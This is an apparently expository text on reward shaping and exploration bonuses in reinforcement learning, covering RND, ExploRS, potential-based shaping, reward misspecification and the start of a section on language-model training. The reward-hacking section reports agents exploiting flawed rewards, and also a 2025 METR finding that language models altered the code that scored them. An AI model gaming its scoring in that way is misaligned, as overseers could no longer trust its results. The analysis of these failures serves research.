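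## Adding exploration bonuses to self-designed rewards

LIRPG and SORS have nothing to learn from until the agent first succeeds. An exploration bonus can guide the agent before then because the bonus depends on how unfamiliar a state is. But the bonus contains no information about the task, so the agent may keep exploring places irrelevant to the task. ExploRS (exploration-guided reward shaping) combines a learned reward with an exploration bonus so that each can make up for the other's weakness.

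### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent visits a state. After $n$ visits it might be $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$. ExploRS uses a version of the second formula:

$$B_w(s) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{(\lambda/B_{\max})^2 + w[\psi(s)]}}.$$

The function $\psi$ groups similar states, and $w$ counts the visits to each group. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and the first term under the root limits it to $B_{\max}$ for a state the agent has never seen. Devidze set both $\lambda$ and $B_{\max}$ to 1, the size of the reward at the goal, which gives the following values.

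| Earlier visits | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 99 | 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Counting visits works less well when the agent sees camera images or exact positions, because it may never see the same state twice. Grouping states avoids this problem if the designer knows which differences to ignore. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts, which use a statistical model of the agent's experience so that visits to similar states partly count as visits to a given state.

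### Prediction errors and the noisy television

The agent can also train a neural network to predict the next observation and receive the prediction error as a bonus. Familiar situations become easy to predict, so their bonus falls.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when an outcome depends on chance. If a network predicts a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, its best prediction is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on every toss, however much the agent practises. An agent rewarded for this error could toss the coin forever. The usual thought experiment replaces the coin with a television that shows random noise, so researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

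Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. Their method, RND, starts with a target network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation $x$, and the bonus is its error:

$$B(x) = \left\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

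The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second network never has to predict a random outcome. An agent watching coin tosses sees only two pictures, heads and tails. Once the second network learns the target's output for both, the bonus disappears.

RND doesn't fully solve the problem if the television keeps showing new pictures. The 2024 paper *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* describes the thought experiment with a screen whose unique images keep triggering a novelty reward. A visit count that treats each image as a separate state has the same weakness. Even with only 1,000 different images, an agent would need 99,000 viewings to reduce the bonus for every image to 0.1.

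*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) instead rewards the agent for errors in its estimates of action values. Random images then attract the agent only if they affect its return. But these errors may do little to guide exploration before the agent has found any reward.

Another option is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. An agent can't get better at predicting a coin toss, so this bonus fades even though the error remains. Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods for this needed too much computation to run at scale. Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to the idea in *Beyond Noisy-tvs* with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. They argue that bonuses based on uncertainty or on the similarity of distributions eventually let an agent escape a noisy television, but only after a lot of experience and computation.

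### What a bonus can find on its own

Burda and colleagues tested RND mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for an expert player. The best earlier methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents trained only on the RND bonus consistently found more than half, and in one run they found 21.

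These agents also scored points, because the way to new rooms leads past keys and doors, but their scores were not consistently high. Once picking up an object became familiar, the agents had no reason to do it again, even if the game gave points for it.

The best agents, which received both the bonus and the game's own reward, often found 22 rooms and occasionally completed the first level. According to Burda and colleagues, this was the first method to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play per run.

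To add exploration bonuses to the game's points, Burda and colleagues had to decide whether the agent's expected rewards should continue past "game over". If its expected bonuses stop there, the agent may avoid a difficult jump that could lead to a new room. If its expected points continue into the next game, it can collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. They therefore used two value estimates, counting future bonuses across games but future points only until the current game ends. Agents trained this way found more rooms than agents for which both rewards stopped at "game over", but their average scores were about the same.

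### The three parts of the ExploRS reward

An agent that explores only for novelty can find a reward without learning to return to it. A learned reward can make the agent return, but needs a first success to learn from. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, proposed in 2022 to train the agent on the sum of the original reward, a learned reward and a bonus:

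$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \bar R(s,a) + R_\phi(s,a) + B_w(s').$$

The bonus depends on the next state $s'$, so the agent receives it immediately after an action that leads to an unfamiliar state. The agent updates the counts after every step. In the simpler experiments, it updates its policy every two episodes and the learned reward $R_\phi$ every five, because updating the reward less often keeps training more stable.

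Like LIRPG, ExploRS learns a reward meant to increase the policy's return under the original reward after its next update. LIRPG has to differentiate the learner's policy, which limits it to policy-gradient methods. ExploRS instead does the calculation for the simple softmax learner from ExpAdaRD, in place of the actual learner. This softmax learner takes one policy-gradient step using designed rewards over a horizon $h$.

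Devidze and colleagues also measure the gradient of the original return at the old policy instead of the updated one, which is reasonable if the update is small. With these two simplifications, the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$\alpha\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)^2\,A^\pi_{\bar R}(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi A^\pi_{\hat R,h}(s,a).$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. The first advantage uses the original reward, and the second uses the designed reward over the limited horizon. The policy's gradient no longer appears.

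A third simplification considers only immediate rewards. (They call this $h=1$, as in ExpAdaRD.) If $R_\phi(s,\pi)$ is the average learned reward of the agent's actions in state $s$, the last factor becomes

$$\nabla_\phi\left[R_\phi(s,a) - R_\phi(s,\pi)\right].$$

In practice the agent estimates the gradient from stored episodes. It compares the original return $\bar G_t$ after each step with a critic's estimate $V(s_t)$ of what the policy usually earns from that state. It also leaves out how often it visits the state. The update is then

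$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\sum_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\left[\bar G_t - V(s_t)\right]\nabla_\phi\left[R_\phi(s_t,a_t) - R_\phi(s_t,\pi)\right].$$

This requires only the recorded episodes and the probability of each action, so ExploRS can also work with a Q-learner.

In the earlier example, the undecided agent happens to walk straight from state 3 of the corridor to the exit, with original returns of 8.1, 9 and 10. If the critic still estimates 0 everywhere, the learned rewards for "right" in states 3, 4 and 5 increase by $2.03\eta$, $2.25\eta$ and $2.5\eta$, and those for "left" decrease by the same amounts. With LIRPG, the increase on the same path was three times as large in state 5 as in state 3, because LIRPG also includes a reward's effect on earlier moves.

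When each action has its own learned reward, every update raises some rewards in a state and lowers others by the same total, which makes loops less likely. After the update above, an agent that moves back and forth between states 4 and 5 gains $2.25\eta$ for each "right" and loses $2.5\eta$ for each "left". Loops remain possible if the agent learns inconsistent rewards in neighbouring states.

The change in an action's learned reward is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))$, so it is largest when the agent is undecided between two actions. A Q-learner that takes a random action 5% of the time chooses its less favoured action with probability 0.025, so its learned rewards change about a tenth as fast as an undecided agent's. The learned reward therefore changes slowly once the agent strongly prefers one action, even if that action is a bad one.

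### How much the combination should help

Devidze analyses a chain with $n_1$ states to the right of the start and $n_2$ to the left. The episode ends when the agent leaves the chain at either end, with a reward of 1 on the right and none on the left. The theorem compares how many steps an agent takes to learn the best policy with and without each part of ExploRS.

The proof assumes a much simpler agent than the experiments do. The agent knows where each action leads, and its environment is deterministic. The bonus starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor $\lambda$ with each visit. It affects the agent's choices but not its value estimates. After the first success, the learned reward becomes potential-based shaping, with the discounted returns from that episode as potentials.

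An agent with only the bonus always prefers the less familiar direction, so it walks back and forth between the ends of the chain. Each round trip takes $n_1+n_2+2$ steps and extends the agent's value estimates back by one state, so it needs $n_1$ round trips. If the agent also has a learned reward, it needs only one round trip, because the first success is enough to set useful rewards for the whole route. The proof also requires the bonus to shrink fast enough, with $\lambda \le \gamma$ for the bonus alone and $\lambda^2 \le \gamma^{n_1}$ for the combination.

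Without a bonus, the expected number of steps is at least $2^{n_1-1}$ according to the theorem. This lower bound is wrong for the chain as described. The proof counts only one path of each length to the goal, but an agent that moves at random can take many paths of the same length. With $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$, a random agent reaches the goal before the other end in 67% of episodes, because the goal is closer. Standard results for random walks give the figures in the last column.

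| Parts in use | Steps in the theorem | With $n_1=20$, $n_2=40$ | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ | at least 524,288 | 11,690 |
| Learned reward only | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ | at least 524,288 | 1,221 |
| Bonus only | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | at most 62 | at most 62 |

Combining the learned reward with the exploration bonus is still the fastest by a factor of about 20, but the advantage is no longer exponential, and the learned reward alone does as well as the bonus alone. The exponential bound would suit a chain in which every wrong move sends the agent back to the start.

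### Experiments with distractors

Devidze tested the full method on CHAIN, ROOM and LINEK. In one version of each environment, only the goal gave a reward, which was 1. The other version added a "distractor" that gave 0.01. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the agent could stay at the goal and collect the reward repeatedly until time ran out.

| Environment | Task | Distractor | Steps per episode | Learners | Runs |
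|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN | Reach a goal 20 states to the right | 15 states to the left | 40 | REINFORCE and Q-learning, with tables | 20 |
| ROOM | Reach a goal in the top-right corner | In the bottom-left room | 30 | REINFORCE, with a table | 20 |
| LINEK | Pick the correct key out of 10, then reach the goal | At the goal, without the correct key | 60 | REINFORCE, with a neural network | 30 |

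In every environment, 5% of actions had an unintended effect. Training lasted 30,000 episodes in CHAIN and ROOM, and 50,000 in LINEK.

The distractor in CHAIN can easily mislead an agent, even though an agent can earn only about 0.1 from it in an episode, compared with nearly 15 at the goal. An agent that moves at random collects the distractor's reward in about one episode in 87, but the goal's in only one in 1,470. A method that learns from its first successes will therefore probably start by learning to move toward the distractor.

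Devidze compared ExploRS with the original reward, the bonus alone, the learned reward alone, and versions of SORS and LIRPG. ExploRS outperformed all of them in both versions of CHAIN, with both learners, and in both versions of LINEK. The ROOM results also favoured ExploRS, and Devidze reports no test in which it did worse than an alternative. Devidze presents the results only as learning curves, without the number of episodes each method needed, so it is hard to say how much faster ExploRS was.

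As expected, the distractors hurt the other learned rewards. SORS, LIRPG and the learned reward alone sometimes failed or led to a poor policy in CHAIN, and all three did worse than the unchanged original reward in LINEK. A learned reward can thus be harmful when the agent's early successes are misleading, and exploration helps by taking the agent past them.

LINEK also contained a mild version of the noisy television problem. One action picked up one of the nine wrong keys at random, and the bonus treated each key as something new. The counts divided the environment into about 110 groups of states, 90 of which involved a wrong key, so most of the available novelty was useless for the task. But the agent could exhaust this novelty, and none of the tests had an endless source of new states.

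The comparison with LIRPG and SORS was indirect. Devidze added the original reward to SORS, which normally trains on its learned reward alone. The "LIRPG" in these tests was a longer-horizon variant of ExploRS's own learned reward, not the method of Zheng and colleagues. This variant also could not run with the Q-learner. The tests did not compare ExploRS with RND or any other bonus based on prediction errors.

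### What remains when the bonus fades

The ExploRS bonus approaches zero in states the agent keeps visiting. In CHAIN, an agent takes up to 1.2 million steps during training, or an average of nearly 20,000 for each of the 61 states. After that many visits, the bonus is about 0.007, which is less than the distractor's reward. But visits are uneven, and a state the agent has seen only 24 times still has a bonus of 0.2.

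After the exploration bonuses fade, the agent still receives the learned reward on top of the original one. The learned reward is not potential-based, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be optimal for the original task. In some experiments, Devidze limited this risk by capping the magnitude of the learned reward at 0.01 for Q-learners and 0.1 for neural networks, so the agent could gain little by neglecting a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

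Tasks that end at the goal are more vulnerable. Suppose the corridor had an ExploRS bonus with $\lambda$ and $B_{\max}$ both equal to the exit reward of 10, and the agent treated the current bonus as permanent. With a bonus of $b$ per step, pacing is worth $b/(1-0.9) = 10b$, while leaving from state 5 is worth 10. Leaving becomes better only when $b$ falls below 1, which takes about 100 visits to each state in the loop.

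A bonus can also fade too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes this as a serious drawback of random network distillation (RND), because the network trained to copy the target can become so accurate that its error, which serves as the bonus, disappears even in places worth exploring.

In ExploRS, the designer has to balance the two signals by choosing the size of the bonus and the learning rate of the reward. Devidze suggests looking for a more principled way to combine them, studying convergence, and testing in larger environments. *Catching Two Birds with One Stone*, by Ma, Li and colleagues, proposes a combination that uses two random networks to reward both novelty and states that have proved valuable.

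*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds its reward from Beta distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. It estimates them with a method that needs little enough computation to work in continuous environments with many dimensions. In tests with extremely sparse rewards, this approach needed less experience and converged more stably than the methods it was compared with.

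### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

The 1999 theorem protects the optimal policies more reliably than waiting for a bonus to fade, but its potentials depend only on the state. A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's history, and its formula may change as a network learns. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to cover such rewards. Its method, PBIM, converts a bonus into a potential-based form that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

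For example, the agent can receive bonuses during an episode and have their discounted total cancelled at the end. If it receives bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in a three-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted total is 1.855. Subtracting $1.855/0.9^2 = 2.29$ from the reward in the last step reduces that total to zero. If every episode ends this way, no policy can gain from collecting bonuses, whatever formula produced them.

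Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in two small environments. In DoorKey, the agent must use a key to open a door on its way to the goal, and in Cliff Walking it must avoid falling off a ledge. PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) added a more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, and proved that it includes every potential-based shaping function.

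A single penalty at the end is impractical when episodes are long. With a discount factor of 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 in the first of 1,000 steps would require a penalty of about 23,000 in the last. Offsetting each bonus soon after the agent receives it avoids such large penalties, but gives the bonus less time to influence what the agent does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* extends this work with shaping that also depends on the action.

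Like any potential, a policy-preserving bonus loses its effect as the agent's value estimates improve. The agent therefore has to find the goal before it learns that exploring brings no net reward.

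## Whether the learner still ends up doing the task

An agent can learn quickly from a designed reward and still learn the wrong behaviour. Whether this happens depends largely on where the method uses the original task, because a mistake there directly affects what the agent learns.

| Method | Where the task enters | What a mistake there does |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The original reward, which the agent still receives | The agent learns the misstated task |
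| ExpRD | Constraints calculated from the optimal action values | The constraints protect the wrong policy |
| ExpAdaRD | Similar constraints, and the target policy's advantages | The teacher also steers the learner towards wrong actions |
| TAMER and COACH | The trainer's judgement | The agent learns whatever the trainer wrongly approves |
| Eureka | The score that picks the best program | The search favours programs that exploit the score |
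| LIRPG and SORS | The original return, in the outer step or the ranking | The learned reward spreads the mistake to more states |
| ExploRS | The original reward, both in the training sum and in updates to the learned reward | Both parts push the agent the same wrong way |

Wrong action values in ExpRD do more damage than bad potentials, which slow learning but don't change the best policy. If the teacher mistakenly rates "left" above "right" in state 3 of the corridor, the constraints force the designed reward to make "left" the better action there, which excludes every reward that would teach the original task.

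None of these methods can correct an original reward that misstates the task. They define success by that reward, or by a score or judgement used in its place, and Devidze's experiments also measure performance by the original reward. If a designer forgets to include a hazard in the reward, these methods teach the agent to ignore the hazard sooner.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. A designer who thought only about grass and dirt roads, for example, has given no real information about a third kind of terrain, whatever value the reward function assigns it. The method infers which objectives could explain the written reward, and the agent then plans cautiously in new environments. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side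 effects.

### Reward hacking and agents that fall short of the optimum

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour like the pacing in the corridor. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that the term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly maximised a flawed reward.

An agent may exploit a flaw in either the designed reward or the original one. If it exploits the designed reward, its return under the original reward stays low, and anyone who measures that return can see the problem. When the flaw is in the original reward, both returns are high, and the designer can discover the problem only by looking at the agent's behaviour.

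Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a substitute reward unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. This condition covers every pair of policies, whereas policy invariance requires only that the best policies stay the same.

The difference matters for an agent that stops learning early. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1.5 for "right" in state 2 of the corridor. The bonus is below the threshold of 1.71, so walking straight to the exit remains optimal. The table compares three policies that start in state 2.

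| Policy | Return with the bonus | Original return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the exit | 8.79 | 7.29 |
| Pace between states 2 and 3 | 7.89 | 0 |
| Go right in states 2 and 3, choose at random in states 4 and 5 | 6.14 | 4.64 |

A learner that switches from the hesitant policy in the last row to pacing increases its designed return but loses all its original return. If training ends there, the agent does none of the task, even though the bonus passes the invariance test.

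The same thing can happen to an agent that has unlimited training time but cannot represent the optimal policy. Neural networks have this limitation when they treat different situations alike. If an agent could do no better than choose at random in states 4 and 5, the hesitant policy would be its best policy for the original task, but the bonus would still make pacing more rewarding.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackability is very hard to achieve when policies may choose actions at random. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them is constant, some change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies from a given starting state, so it is unhackable. ExpRD's margin would rule out this particular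 bonus, but its constraints do not stop a designed reward from ranking two imperfect policies in the wrong order.

### When the reward changes during training

Proofs about optimal policies also leave out many components of modern learners. Bahrpeyma examines how a changing reward interacts with those components.

Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw random samples to train on. Each stored step keeps the reward the agent received at the time. Suppose a designer sees an agent pacing in the corridor and cuts the bonus for "right" in state 2 from 2 to a harmless 1. If the buffer holds 100 copies of that step, 90 of them with the old bonus, the agent trains on an average bonus of 1.9. From state 2, pacing is then worth 10 and walking to the exit is worth only 9.19. Walking becomes the better choice once at least 30 of the 100 copies have the new bonus.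 This agent will soon collect them by pacing, but in a buffer of a million steps the old reward can persist for a long time.

The designer can recalculate the stored rewards instead, though with potentials this is easy to get wrong. Suppose all potentials were 0 when the agent stored its steps, and the designer then sets them to the optimal state values. If the software updates only the potential of the state where each step ends, the reward is 8.1 for moving from state 5 to state 4 and 9 for moving back. Going back and forth forever is then worth 85.3, compared with 10 for leaving. Updating the potentials at both ends changes the two rewards to −1.9 and 0, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

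Updating the potentials at both ends of each stored transition makes the stored rewards consistent with the 1999 theorem, but only until the next revision. The learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials does not cover this procedure. Bahrpeyma raises this point about *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. The method's published description does not make clear which kind of recalculation it uses, and either kind would need a further argument to establish the guarantee.

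Storing both original potentials with each step preserves the reward as the agent received it. But a training batch then mixes rewards from different periods, so the target for the value estimates still keeps changing. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best. Learners such as PPO, which discard their data after each round of updates, avoid the storage problem but still have to adjust to the new reward.

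Value estimates take time to adjust when rewards change. Suppose an actor–critic agent has mastered the corridor and its critic is accurate, and the designer then raises the potential of state 3 by 2. Stepping left from state 4, which is the wrong move, now earns an extra 1.8 immediately. The agent receives the matching penalty of 2 when it leaves state 3, but the critic's estimate for that state does not include the penalty yet. The estimated advantage of stepping left therefore rises from −1.71 to +0.09, and the agent learns to make this mistake until the critic's estimate adjusts.

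Reward normalisation can also break the cancellation. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their typical size. A fixed divisor would preserve the cancellation, but this one changes. Suppose state 3 has the earlier potential of 2.22 and the divisor doubles between entering and leaving it. The gain on entering would still be 2, but the loss on leaving would shrink from 2.22 to 1.11, or 1 after discounting, so the loop would give a net discounted reward of 1. Real divisors change more gradually, so the error per step is usually much smaller. Large bonuses can also inflate the divisor and so shrink the task's own reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the bonuses and the task reward separately and considering separate normalisation where their relative size matters.

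### Why rewards change more slowly than policies

These delays are a reason to revise the reward less often than the policy. If a critic corrects 10% of its error on each visit to a state, 59% of the error remains after five visits and about 10% after 22. A designer who changed the reward every five visits would add new errors while much of the old error remained. It also takes many episodes to tell whether a reward is helping, since the policy has to respond to it first.

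Waiting longer between revisions also has a drawback, because the learner spends more time on guidance that no longer fits. Bahrpeyma finds no general rule for how often to revise the reward, and the experiments do not suggest one. ExpAdaRD did about as well with rare revisions as with frequent ones, while the better interval for Kwon and colleagues' method depended on the task. Bahrpeyma found papers by following citations rather than searching systematically, and may therefore have missed a useful result.

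Bahrpeyma correctly reports Müller and Kudenko's finding that shifting a potential changes how well a neural-network learner performs. But Bahrpeyma also credits MacGlashan and colleagues with showing that human feedback behaves like an advantage, which is more than their experiment with the virtual dog established. Bahrpeyma also cites a local convergence result for COACH without mentioning the failures that Shah and colleagues found in the version people use in practice.

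### Faults in rewards that people write

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications on autonomous driving, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A car sometimes has to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian, so this penalty can discourage good driving. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail and found no separation between the shaping and the reward that defined the task, and no discussion of whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

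Knox and colleagues then compared a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space, which almost anyone would consider the better outcome. They could calculate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. For example, on a ten-kilometre trip, a reward of 1 per kilometre with a penalty of 3 for crashing gives a return of 2 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

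They also worked out how much risk each reward tolerates. Let $p$ be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

If the penalty in the example were 15, a crash would return −10 and a successful trip 10, so $p$ would be 0.5. Driving would then be worthwhile if there were less than one crash per successful trip, or roughly one every 15 kilometres. For driving to be worthwhile only with less than one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

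Under each of the nine rewards, a policy could crash at least 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers and still count as acceptable. The estimate is rough, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, but neither could explain a gap this large.

One argument for small penalties is that an agent that drives badly will learn to stay still if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty would then be part of a temporary designed reward, and the original reward would keep the true penalty.

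Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, watched what went wrong and adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well enough.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

Trial-and-error design can produce a reward that suits one learner and fails with others. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Its score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which it is not hungry. A reward function has four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learners on each of 5,196 such functions.

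The best rewards for one learner were rarely the best for another. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between reward rankings was 0.07 for learners with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for learners with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One reward led to a total score of about 94,000 over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99. Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

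The low correlations may partly have other causes. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, and many of the 5,196 rewards did not specify the task correctly. Chance differences between runs also lower the correlations. But changing the learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, and the correlation was low in that case too.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to design a reward and choose a learner for the same task. All of them had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

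One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of the four situations. Of the participants, 83% chose values by rating situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER is built to use such ratings. Shaping was added by 97% of participants, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

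According to Booth and colleagues, 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts had overfitted their reward. A reward counted as overfitted if one the participant had rejected did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because a rejected reward could meet it with any of the three. The evidence that experts misstate even a simple task is stronger, because Booth and colleagues checked it by solving the task under each reward.

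Eureka's search selects reward programs using PPO alone, so they run the same risk. The speed-ups that Devidze reports for Q-learners trained on ExpRD's rewards may not carry over to other algorithms either.

### More capable agents

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the size of the agent's model, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

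For example, the bonus of 5 in state 4 of the corridor helped a short-sighted planner but would trap one that planned without limit.

The agents of 2022 were far less capable than current ones, and much of the later evidence comes from language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the newest models sometimes altered the code that scored them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes most known examples of reward hacking as unintended but benign. It also reviews proposals to limit how strongly an agent optimises a reward that may be wrong. Invariance guarantees the right behaviour only if the agent optimises fully, so these proposals conflict with relying on it. Stopping optimisation early may protect against a flawed original reward, but in the corridor with the bonus of 1.5, it could leave the agent pacing.

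### Checking a reward

If the environment is small enough to solve, a designer can find the optimal policy under the designed reward and measure its return under the original reward. Booth and colleagues checked their participants' rewards this way. The test detects every loop that changes the best policy, but it misses problems with agents that stop early and requires a full model of the environment.

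In larger environments, a designer can still compare a few trajectories by hand, as Knox and colleagues did with the crash and the parked car. This takes minutes and needs no training, but it reveals only the faults someone thought to look for.

A more general comparison is a distance between reward functions. Gleave and colleagues proposed one in 2021, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first puts each reward into a standard form,

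$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right],$$

where the designer chooses the distributions of the random states $S$ and $S'$ and the random action $A$. If $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution, any potential-based shaping cancels out. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and at most 1.

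Such a distance does not show whether a particular difference matters. As the bonus for "right" in state 2 of the corridor grows, the distance from the original reward increases gradually, but the best policy changes abruptly at a bonus of 1.71. The distance also depends on the steps chosen to calculate it, some of which may be impossible in the real environment. Because the measure needs a correct reward for comparison, it cannot detect that the original is wrong.

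The metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a person's ranking of outcomes with the ranking implied by a reward function. For example, a person might rank a successful drive above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. A reward function that ranks the successful drive first, the crash second and staying parked last matches the person's preferences on two of the three pairs.

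The metric compares distributions of trajectories, so it can include risky choices, such as a 1% chance of a crash versus staying parked. But according to the paper, it may mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. It also cannot test behaviour that nobody has ranked, such as an exploit that only a trained agent would find. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them.

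A learned reward needs a further check because it may fit its data well and still fail once an agent optimises it. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) prove in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But an error that looks low on the data may not be small enough, because training can take the agent into situations that were rare in the data. SORS reduces this risk by refitting its reward as the agent collects new trajectories.

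The most useful check during training is to measure the original return regularly and report it separately from the designed return. If the designed return rises while the original return falls, the agent is probably exploiting the designed reward. When the original reward is sparse, a slow learner and an agent stuck in a loop both score zero, so someone also has to watch what the agent does.

Bahrpeyma recommends comparing a method that changes its rewards with no shaping, with the best fixed potential, and with the same method when its revisions are switched off. ExpAdaRD lacked the last comparison. Bahrpeyma also recommends giving the method deliberately misleading guidance to see how badly it fails.

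All these measurements depend on the situations in which the designer tests the agent. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose a faulty reward and shows them to the designer, who can correct it. In one case, a simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, although a simple measure of difficulty had rated such roads as easy. The search led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. But these tests used a simulated designer that already had the true reward, whereas a person would have to recognise each fault and know how to fix it.

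## Designed rewards in the training of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In a typical case, the model writes a long solution to a maths problem and receives one reward at the end, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no answer key, so a second model, called the judge, scores the finished answer.

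Generating an answer is a decision problem with a sparse reward. Only the last action can earn a reward, so in a 500-token answer the first 499 tokens earn nothing. The state is the question plus the text so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in some methods, the next line of the solution. Each action is added to the end of the text, so it leads to exactly one new state.

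Many researchers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers include a correct one. In the other 92% or so, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. A language model has learned a great deal from text, though, so it finds a first reward far more often than an agent that starts with random moves. Working out which steps earned the reward is harder. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a wrong step in a correct solution as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

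### Rewards for single steps

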